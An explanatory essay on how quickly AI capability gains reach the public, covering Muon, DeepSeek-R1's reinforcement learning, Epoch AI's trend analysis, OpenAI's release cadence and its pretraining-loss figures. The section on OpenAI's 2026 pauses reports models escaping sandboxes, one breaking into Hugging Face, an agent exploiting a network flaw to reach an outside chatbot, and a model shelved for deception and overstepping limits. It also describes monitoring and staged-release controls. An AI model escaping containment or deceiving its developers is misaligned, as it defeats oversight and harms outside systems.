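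Moonshot could move quickly because Muon was public. Jordan had published the code, the results and a list of open problems, and contest entrants had already done the small tests at their own expense, so Moonshot could begin with models several times larger. Its two teams also overlapped. Jingyuan Liu and Jianlin Su, listed first and second on the February paper, both worked on K2, so they knew about the rising attention scores in Moonlight and could look for them in the new model.

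Replacing the optimizer is also a fairly contained change. Moonshot could replace AdamW without redesigning the network, collecting different text or buying other chips. The optimizer is used only during training, so the software that serves the model to users needs no changes. Matching the size of Muon's updates to AdamW's removed much of the tuning that a new optimizer would otherwise need. Replacing LSTMs with Transformers was a far larger change, because it altered the model itself.

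Moonshot still took a risk, because no one had published a Muon run anywhere near K2's size and QK-Clip was new. But K2 was cheap by the standards of the largest companies. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, its pretraining cost about $4 million. Grok 4's compute was about 170 times larger and would cost nearly $700 million at the same price. K2 was therefore a frontier run for Moonshot but not for the industry, and no public evidence shows whether anyone has used Muon to train a model of Grok 4's size, or how long it took to get there.

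Wen and colleagues published their comparison in September 2025, two months after K2's release. They forecast that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters, so a laboratory that had waited for a careful independent test might well have dropped Muon.

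## Reasoning models, which needed no new pretraining run

Unlike Muon, reasoning models didn't need a new pretraining run, because a laboratory can train an existing pretrained model to write out its working, often at great length, before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published the fullest account of this training. The company's main reinforcement-learning run took about eight days, on a model that had taken nearly two months to pretrain.

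### Rewarding correct answers

The training uses problems whose answers software can check, such as a mathematics problem with a single numerical answer or a programming task with a set of tests. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how it works. At each step the model makes 16 separate attempts at each of 32 problems. Software rewards an attempt for a correct answer and for putting its working in the required place, but nothing grades the working itself. The software then compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem:

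A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and A_i is its advantage. Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 15 percent chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, so the method works best when the pretrained model can already solve some of the problems.

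A model's attempts at a problem reach the correct answer more often when they recheck a step or try a second approach, so training makes the model do both more often. DeepSeek gave its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, no examples of this behavior. The model's answers still grew steadily longer during training, and its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make DeepSeek-R1, the company started again from the same pretrained model, trained it on several thousand examples of readable reasoning, and then trained it further on a mix that also included general questions. The final model scored 83.3 percent on a test of following instructions, compared with 46.6 percent for R1-Zero. Its AIME score of 79.8 percent was about the same as R1-Zero's.

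### Eight days after a two-month run

The pretrained model was DeepSeek-V3. Its costs come from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and those of the later stages from Guo and colleagues.

| Stage | Chips | Time | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining V3 | 2,048 | about 54 days | 2,664,000 |
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 512 | about 8 days | 101,000 |
| Training R1 | 512 | about 80 hours | 41,000 |
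| Preparing examples for R1 | n/a | n/a | 5,000 |

The three later stages together used 5.5 percent as many chip-hours as pretraining. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 25 days later, on 20 January 2025. Work on the two overlapped, though, because DeepSeek had used a model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning before releasing V3.

The reinforcement-learning algorithm was also older than either model. DeepSeek published it in February 2024, 11 months before R1. The method needed no new pretraining run, which is the longest step, but going from algorithm to product still took at least as long as Muon's nine and a half months.

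DeepSeek may have lost some of that time to small tests. Guo and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but AIME scores consistently failed to improve, and the answers grew longer and repetitive. The method worked on models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek says good results at about 30 billion gave it the confidence to scale up to full size. A laboratory that had tested only the two smallest models would probably have dropped the idea.

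Model size isn't the only factor. DeepSeek later trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, for about 10,000 steps, and it scored 22.3 percent on AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for the ordinary version of the same model. The test also addressed a doubt about V3, whose pretraining text included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Qwen2-Math-7B could not have learned from an OpenAI reasoning model, because it came out in August 2024, before OpenAI had released one.

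### From GPT-4o to o3

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, four months after GPT-4o. The full o1 followed in December. OpenAI announced o3 the same month but did not release it until April 2025.

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). As of September 2026, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

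| Model | Release date | ECI | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.8 | 132.2–139.3 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 133.1 | 128.6–135.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | 137.3–140.8 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |

OpenAI's best score rose by 18.3 points in 11 months. At the rate of progress before reasoning models, about 6 points a year, that would have taken three years. GPT-4.5 took two years of preparation and a much larger pretraining run. It scored 137.6, 11.4 points above GPT-4 but five points below o1.

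Better pretraining explains little of o3's lead over GPT-4o. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a trend to OpenAI's published figures, and on that trend loss fell by only about 0.02 between the two models' release dates. GPT-4o and o3 therefore probably had roughly equal pretraining loss.

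It is less clear whether they had the same pretrained model, because OpenAI doesn't say which one each reasoning model uses. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* explains that outsiders guess from prices and the date a model's knowledge ends. One guess is that the o3 announced in December was built on GPT-4o, while the version released in April used the newer GPT-4.1. If so, OpenAI did pretrain another model in the meantime, but the method had already worked without it. DeepSeek's case is firmer evidence because the company names the model it started from.

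### Testing for an acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress:

- the ECI
- the time horizon calculated by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete half the time
- an index of several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that models solve by writing code.

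For each measure, the study compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a certain date. It fitted each curve to the early data and used it to predict the later results. It then added one more data point, refitted the curves and repeated the test. The main criterion, chosen in advance, was the average error over the following six months. The study also checked whether leaving out individual results would change which curve performed best. It describes this check as approximate and not a formal statistical test.

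On the first three measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The reasoning line began in 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. It started higher than the other line and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the study couldn't determine a growth rate. The two-line curve also benefited from hindsight, since the researchers already knew when reasoning models had arrived. Using data up to the summer of 2026, Epoch AI estimates that ECI scores rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others.

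WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. One possible reason is that it covers only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. Another is that models get just five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions. The other three measures draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can check answers, so progress may have sped up less in other areas. But software can score WeirdML's tasks too. If the lack of training for WeirdML's conditions explains its result, the gains depend on what laboratories choose to train for as well as on what they can check.

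### A discovery or a low starting point

The break in 2024 has two possible explanations. One is that laboratories discovered something and got it into products quickly because they didn't have to pretrain a new model. The other is that they had been using very little compute for reinforcement learning and could increase that amount much faster than their total compute.

The early jump favors the first explanation. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, Epoch AI's line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above its line for other models, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. By the end of February 2025 the gap was 8.3 points, so more than half of it was there from the start.

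The low starting point helps to explain why the gap kept growing. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. At those costs, a company could use ten times as much post-training compute and add only 9 percent to the total. OpenAI says it developed o3 with ten times more reinforcement-learning compute and longer reasoning before each answer. o3 came out four months after o1, while the compute of frontier runs grows only about fivefold a year. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar increase between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4.

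The two explanations are compatible. Epoch AI argues that new techniques introduced around September 2024 made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and let a laboratory reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. Without them, the extra compute would have achieved much less. The techniques probably caused most of the initial jump, and the rapid increase in compute probably caused most of the faster progress that followed.

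If so, progress should slow once reinforcement learning uses about as much compute as pretraining. Reaching that level from 1 percent takes only two tenfold increases, and afterwards reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as the total budget. The ECI showed no slowdown by June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, half a point above the trend. However, OpenAI's pretraining loss had begun to fall faster early that year, and similar improvements elsewhere could have hidden a slowdown.

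The blogger nostalgebraist, in a recent addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), argues that the 2024 break was really a speed-up at OpenAI, which then pulled ahead of everyone else, and that Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. The ECI scores broadly support this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5.

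Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, months before its progress sped up. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused both speed-ups, as nostalgebraist suspects, then knowing the method was not enough, and a company's progress sped up only when it put a lot of compute into reinforcement learning. Others think Anthropic's research sped up because coding assistants had become much better by late 2025. Benchmark scores alone can't separate the two causes.

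Post-training has kept contributing since the first jump, at least in open-weight models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026), Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose pretrained versions had equal loss. Their ECI scores still rose over time, 52 percent as fast as the best scores among all open-weight reasoning models, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models.

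Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI has released no details of how it trained the o1 models, so how long the method itself took to mature is unknown. The first successful test could have come anywhere from a few months to well over a year before September 2024.

### Predicting the rest of a run

Until recently, laboratories had no scaling law for reinforcement learning as reliable as those for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues, most of them working at Meta, set out to find one. Their experiments took more than 400,000 chip-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters learning to solve mathematics problems. Every 100 steps they measured its pass rate on 1,000 problems kept out of the training data. They fitted this curve:

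R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C chip-hours, and R_0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain. The curve is S-shaped and can't exceed 100 percent, unlike a scaling law for loss.

The formula separates how fast a method learns from how well it ends up performing. Suppose two methods start at a pass rate of 30 percent and have B = 1.5. The fast one has a ceiling of 55 percent and a C_mid of 2,000 chip-hours, and the slow one has a ceiling of 65 percent and a C_mid of 6,000 chip-hours.

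| Chip-hours | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 48% | 42% |
| 16,000 | 54% | 58% |
| 100,000 | 55% | 64% |

A laboratory that compared pass rates after 4,000 chip-hours would choose the wrong method. Khatri and colleagues found real reversals of this kind. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the pass rate at which it levelled off. Larger batches had the same effect. A laboratory can predict such a reversal by fitting the curve to early results.

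The team also scaled up in stages. It tested single changes for about 4,000 chip-hours each, combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL, and then ran that recipe for 16,000 chip-hours with one change removed at a time. Some gains overlapped. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer had raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by itself, but removing it from the full recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it did help a larger one.

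The largest run took 100,000 chip-hours. A curve fitted to the first half, excluding the earliest 1,500 chip-hours, predicted a pass-rate ceiling of 0.645, and the pass rate leveled off at about 0.65. The ceilings from three repeated smaller runs had varied by up to 0.015 either way, so the forecast's error was within the normal variation between runs. The power law normally used for pretraining did far worse, predicting from the same data that the model would eventually solve every problem. ScaleRL was also predictable on Llama 4 Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model, where the team forecast the result at 45,000 chip-hours from the first 16,000.

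The 100,000-hour forecast covered only a doubling of compute, while OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss covered a ten-thousandfold increase. Khatri and colleagues also predicted the rest of a run from its first part, rather than predicting a large model's results from small models. If the largest run used 80 chips, as the team's setup suggests, it lasted about 52 days and the forecast was available after 26. Developers could use such a forecast to stop a disappointing run halfway, but not to decide whether to start it.

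The curve would not have prevented DeepSeek's early mistake either. Fitted to the 7-billion-parameter model's flat results, it would have predicted more flat results and would not have shown how a 32-billion-parameter model would perform. The method also depends on stable training, and the team's own starting recipe broke down after about 3,500 chip-hours, when the software was cutting off more than a tenth of the answers for being too long.

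Khatri and colleagues left to future work a scaling law that covers model size, pretraining compute and the amount of training data. They found that, with a fixed batch size, the balance between the number of problems and the number of attempts at each hardly mattered. A successor, *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), examines the related question of how best to scale the compute used to generate attempts.

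### Longer tasks make the route longer

Reinforcement learning was quick for R1-Zero partly because each attempt was short and easy to check. The model generated 8,192 attempts at a time, enough for 16 training steps, so the run of 10,400 steps needed 650 rounds of attempts. Each round, including the training, took about 18 minutes. More chips can produce more attempts at once, but the next round can't start until the model has trained on the last one.

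Slower tasks would make the run longer. If checking the answers added an hour to each round, the run would take 35 days instead of eight. If each attempt took a day, 650 rounds would take almost two years. DeepSeek had this problem with software engineering tasks. Guo and colleagues say evaluation took so long that they did little reinforcement learning on those tasks, and R1 was not much better at them than V3.

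Laboratories can avoid some of the waiting by letting rounds overlap. In Khatri and colleagues' chosen setup, some chips generate attempts continuously while others update the model. Some attempts come from a slightly outdated version, but the model reached about the same ceiling with less compute. Results were best when training could get up to eight steps ahead of generation. With R1-Zero's batch size, eight steps is half a round, so this limit would remove little of the delay if every attempt took a day.

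## From finished model to public release at OpenAI

When training ends, a company still has to test the model and decide who may use it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, about seven months later. According to the model's system card, OpenAI spent those months evaluating it, looking for ways it could do harm, and improving both the model and its safeguards. More than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, tried to provoke harmful behavior. OpenAI used some of their findings to train the model further, for example to refuse requests for help making dangerous chemicals.

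This work changed GPT-4's behavior but added little to its knowledge. The GPT-4 Technical Report gives average scores on multiple-choice exam questions of 73.7 percent for the pretrained model and 74.0 percent for the post-trained one. GPT-4 could therefore pass those exams months before its public release.

### A release every two months

OpenAI now releases models far more often. The table covers its main releases since GPT-5 and leaves out smaller models and the slower "Pro" versions. The scores are from Epoch AI, whose data end in August 2026. The date for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

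| Model | Release date | Days since previous | ECI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | n/a | 150.0 | n/a |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 | 149.6 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 | 153.3 | +3.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | 156.2 | +2.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 | 156.5 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 | 158.7 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 | 161.1 | +2.4 |
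| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 | n/a | n/a |

The average time between releases is 58 days. This doesn't measure how long each finished model waited for release, because OpenAI can test one model while it trains the next. The 90 percent intervals for the scores after GPT-5's extend at least a point either way, so the smallest changes in score mean little.

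OpenAI often doesn't say which pretrained model a release is built on, and you can't tell from the version number alone. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, whom Willison quotes, explained that the number reflects the order of release, the relationship to other models and the size of the improvement.

The evidence for a different pretrained model is strongest for GPT-6 Astra. Sanders ranked the names by size, from smallest to largest, as Luna, Terra, Sol and Astra. If Astra is a larger network than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI can't have made it by giving Sol more post-training. At launch, Astra also cost 2.5 times as much per token as Sol. But Astra's pretrained model could be months older than the release.

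GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each came four weeks after the previous release, which is too short to start and finish a frontier run. They may be existing models with further post-training, although OpenAI could have started a new run before the previous release. GPT-6.2 Astra may likewise be GPT-6 Astra with more post-training. There is little evidence about whether GPT-5.5 came from a new run.

Another clue is the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, because a laboratory can't easily change it after pretraining. Willison cites a test in which seven models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Luna, split the same 31 samples into identical numbers of tokens, so some of them could share a pretrained model. But the seven include models of several sizes, so OpenAI has evidently used the same tokenizer for more than one pretrained model.

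### The pauses of August and September 2026

In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, describes the model as a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI never planned to release.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited that incident and early signs that Astra might reach "Critical", the top level of cyber ability in the company's safety framework. It also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest model OpenAI planned to release. The company had also put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’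 Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating, which required stronger safeguards. The system card followed two days later.

The second pause began on 20 September. An agent in training on a search task exploited a flaw in the network settings and sent questions to a chatbot outside the company. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

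The delay can exceed those 11 days. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that OpenAI decided not to resume the affected run and planned a new one with more measures to keep the model on task. If the abandoned run had already taken four weeks, repeating that work would bring the total delay to almost six weeks. After three escapes during outside cybersecurity tests, Anthropic also paused inessential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability.

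The release dates show little of this. The six intervals between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 56 days, and GPT-6 Astra came out 56 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, despite the August pause. The next interval was 75 days, slightly shorter than the 77 days between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, before either pause. Both Astra models might have come out sooner without the pauses, but two intervals are too few to measure the effect. The run that OpenAI put on hold may also have been meant for a later model.

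### GPT-6.1 Astra

*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) summarizes the Wall Street Journal's report of 28 September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more prone than earlier models to deception and to overstepping its limits in pursuit of a task.

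If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October, it would have come out 17 to 47 days before GPT-6.2 Astra. Any improvement the two models shared was delayed by that long, unless it reached the public first in a smaller model. This may have happened with some improvements, because OpenAI released the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra by 26 October, and models with the same version number may share training data, according to Sanders.

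If the September pause covered GPT-6.2 Astra, it also limits when the model's training could have finished. If training finished before 20 September, the model waited at least 58 days for release. If training continued after 1 October, OpenAI finished it and did all the remaining checks within 47 days. The second seems more likely, since the company had just seen GPT-6.1 Astra fail and had reason to train its successor further. Either way, the final wait was probably much shorter than GPT-4's seven months.

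### Staff first, then the public

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes three stages: research, use by employees, and release to outside users. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust the model's alignment. Employees then use the model for ordinary work, with access to the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. 日本時事新聞, following OpenAI's own description, calls this a large change in risk. Before giving employees the model, OpenAI tests its alignment and whether monitors can catch dangerous actions. One test replays records of employees' work with Codex, the company's coding assistant, to see how the new model would behave in the same situations.

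Before a public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and reviews the alerts that monitors raised while employees used the model. Outside organizations test the most capable models. For GPT-6 Astra, the testers included the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

Some of this takes time no matter how many testers a company has. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks and employees give it 10,000 tasks a day. OpenAI should expect to wait about ten days for one example, and longer to find out whether a fix has worked. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company says that requiring stronger evidence slows releases but makes it more confident when it goes ahead.

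OpenAI wants some of the checks to start earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that a laboratory should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. That would add work before the model is finished, but might leave less to discover afterwards.

### When a capability exists

A company can use a new ability well before its customers can. In September 2026 OpenAI used an unreleased model to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. It had 10,000 agents work together, more than it usually offers the public. People outside the company could read the result while the model remained unavailable to them.

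A sudden advance inside the company may also look gradual from outside. In a post that Willison quotes, an OpenAI security employee wrote that the jumps in ability behind the year's security incidents were "so fast and so sudden" that the company had struggled to adapt its defenses.

Anthropic has added a step between internal use and general release. In April 2026 it gave selected organizations, but not the public, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity skills. It released its next leading model for general use, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Most customers therefore waited about two months for a new top model from Anthropic. That wait doesn't measure Mythos Preview's own lag, since Fable 5 may have included later work. Mythos Preview's first outside use and first public use were separate events, and a graph of progress could reasonably use either date.

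Most such graphs use the public release date, which can distort the pace of progress when the wait between finishing a model and releasing it changes. GPT-4 and GPT-5 came out about 29 months apart, and their Epoch AI scores differ by 24 points. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after finishing it. If it released GPT-5 after only two, it finished the two models 34 months apart, and progress inside the company was about 15 percent slower than it appears from the release dates. If reviews grew longer instead, public progress would look slower than progress inside the company until the wait stopped growing.

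### Many gains in one release

Yann Dubois helps decide what goes into an OpenAI release, as co-lead of the group that combines other teams' improvements in the final post-training run. In The Transcript Desk's interview *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, he said that perhaps half of the teams get their work into a given model and the others catch up in the next one. A cycle of work can last months in the early stages of training and only days near the end.

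Longer gaps between releases therefore make each step look larger. Suppose improvements arrive steadily at 14 ECI points a year, Epoch AI's estimate for recent reasoning models, and each release includes everything finished so far. If releases are T years apart, each one adds 14·T points, and the average wait between finishing an improvement and releasing it is T/2 years. A release every 58 days adds 2.2 points with an average wait of 29 days, while a yearly release adds 14 points with an average wait of six months.

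From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's successive releases gained an average of 1.8 points, and the largest gain was 3.7 points. A customer who switched directly from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen an 11-point gain.

If releases stay equally frequent, a longer review delays the improvements from one release to the next but doesn't make them larger. They grow when a company cancels a release or spaces its releases further apart. By shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI may have combined two smaller improvements into one larger one, if GPT-6.2 Astra kept the improvements of the model it replaced.

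Frequent releases can't spread a gain over several smaller steps if it arrives all at once. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 6 August 2024 and released its first reasoning models 37 days later. OpenAI's best ECI score rose by 7.6 points in that step, twice the largest step in the table.

Users may notice a jump even when measured progress is steady. Dubois thinks that progress is mostly continuous, but that models become useful for real work only once they are reliable enough, and that OpenAI's models reached that point around December 2025. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a mistake at any step spoils the result. A model that errs on 2 percent of steps finishes the task correctly 13 percent of the time. If OpenAI halves the error rate three times, to 0.25 percent, the model succeeds 78 percent of the time. The error rate falls by the same proportion each time, but at some point an employee stops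 redoing the model's work and starts relying on it.

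## OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, 2022 to 2026

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, gives the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to one the company had not released. These figures show how pretraining alone has progressed, whereas benchmark scores also reflect post-training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that the figures help competitors see where the company stands. He published them because he wants AI developers to adopt limits based partly on loss, and to cross each limit only once they can monitor their models well enough.

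### What OpenAI measured

The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, and the company kept it out of the training data. OpenAI had used text of the same kind to forecast GPT-4's loss. A loss of 0.99 on this text means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 37 percent. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to 40 percent, and a loss of 0.76 to 47 percent.

Aubard's *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (2026) reports the rounded values that Pachocki gave for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, gives more exact values for later models.

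| Model | Release date | Loss on OpenAI's code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Internal model | unreleased in November 2026 | 0.732 |

Loss didn't fall with every release, because OpenAI sometimes followed a large model with a smaller one. GPT-4.5, for example, had a lower loss than o3, which came out seven weeks later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. He thinks pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3 in February 2026, although GPT-5.5, released that April, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5.

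### METR's two lines

Two days after OpenAI published the figures, Cotra and Denain analyzed them for METR. They plotted each model's loss against its release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend:

L(t) = L_b + s_1·(T − t) before the bend

L(t) = L_b − s_2·(t − T) after it

T is the date of the bend, L_b is the loss at that date, and s_1 and s_2 are the yearly falls in loss before and after it. In the best fit, the bend is in February 2026, s_1 is about 0.022 and s_2 is about 0.156, so loss fell 7.1 times faster after the bend. METR left the unreleased model out of the fit.

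A small change in the data can alter that ratio considerably, because the fit has four adjustable numbers and very few points. At most five of the 12 models are on the steep part. The slope of the gentle part depends heavily on GPT-3.5. Without that model, the slope would be much flatter and the ratio higher, because loss fell by only 0.008 in the two years from GPT-4 to o3. Comparing only the largest models gives a lower ratio of about four, since loss fell by 0.017 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and by 0.067 a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, METR gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

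Release dates also distort the trend, because a model's loss is settled when pretraining ends, often months before release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before it launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 that November, but a chart of release dates puts GPT-4 after GPT-3.5's launch, as if the improvement came later. A constant delay between pretraining and release would make the bend appear later than it was, without changing either slope. A shrinking delay would make the recent fall look too steep. If GPT-6.2 Astra was released two months sooner after pretraining than the first model after the bend was, the fall took about eleven months instead of nine, and the later slope would be 0.13 a year. That is still almost six times the earlier slope, so release delays can explain only a small part of the change.

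The timing of Pachocki's forecast depends heavily on which rate of decline continues. He expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though Aubard notes that Pachocki calls this an extrapolation and doesn't know which abilities they would be. Starting from the internal model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four months at the new rate. At the old rate, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70 and almost two and a half years to reach 0.68.

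### Could the bend be an artifact?

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits its test set is small. A small test set makes each value less certain, but it is less likely to produce a long decline, since every model is tested on the same text.

A change of tokenizer could also distort the curve. OpenAI's figures are averages per token, and GPT-4o splits text differently from GPT-4. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and 950 under the new one, and a model's total error on the file is 900 either way. Its loss is 0.90 with the old tokenizer and 0.95 with the new one. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the switch could have hidden some real progress around 2024 and made the curve look too flat. But it can't explain a steep fall two years later. The tokenizer test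 that Willison cites suggests that OpenAI used one tokenizer from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Luna, a period that covers much of the fall.

Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, so they might improve on a test made of code without improving as much elsewhere. Ivanov checked this for 19 open-weight reasoning models by measuring the loss of their pretrained versions on code, web text and a mixture of other material. The three measures were strongly correlated, and using one instead of another hardly changed the results. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out for OpenAI's models, because open-weight developers may choose their training text differently.

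Training choices can also change loss without changing how good the finished product is. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says a developer can do this by altering how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, giving the model additional training goals, or training it on text formatted differently from the test, 机器之心 reports. Kaplan raises these as ways to get around a limit on loss, but they could also accidentally distort a historical record. Outsiders can't rule them out unless OpenAI publishes more about each run.

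### What may have caused it

If compute grows at a steady rate, loss should fall by less each year. Under the invented scaling law from the first section, increasing compute from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP lowers loss by 0.10, and increasing it from 10^25 to 10^26 lowers loss by another 0.08. For loss to fall faster each year, a laboratory needs faster growth in compute, better methods, or better data.

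OpenAI's chart doesn't show how much compute each model used, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would also like to see plotted. The compute needed for the fall in loss can be roughly estimated from the company's naming convention, in which half a version number stands for a tenfold increase in compute. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, by 0.034 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and by 0.115 from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. If each tenfold increase lowers loss by 0.08, the last fall is equivalent to about 27 times more compute. If each lowers it by only 0.034, the figure is about 2,400. Frontier compute growing fivefold a year would increase about 16x over the 21 months between the two models. Ordinary growth could therefore account for most of the fall, or methods and data could have had to contribute the equivalent of another 150x. Since later tenfold increases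 should lower loss by less than earlier ones, the true figure is probably well above 27, unless GPT-4.5 used its compute unusually poorly.

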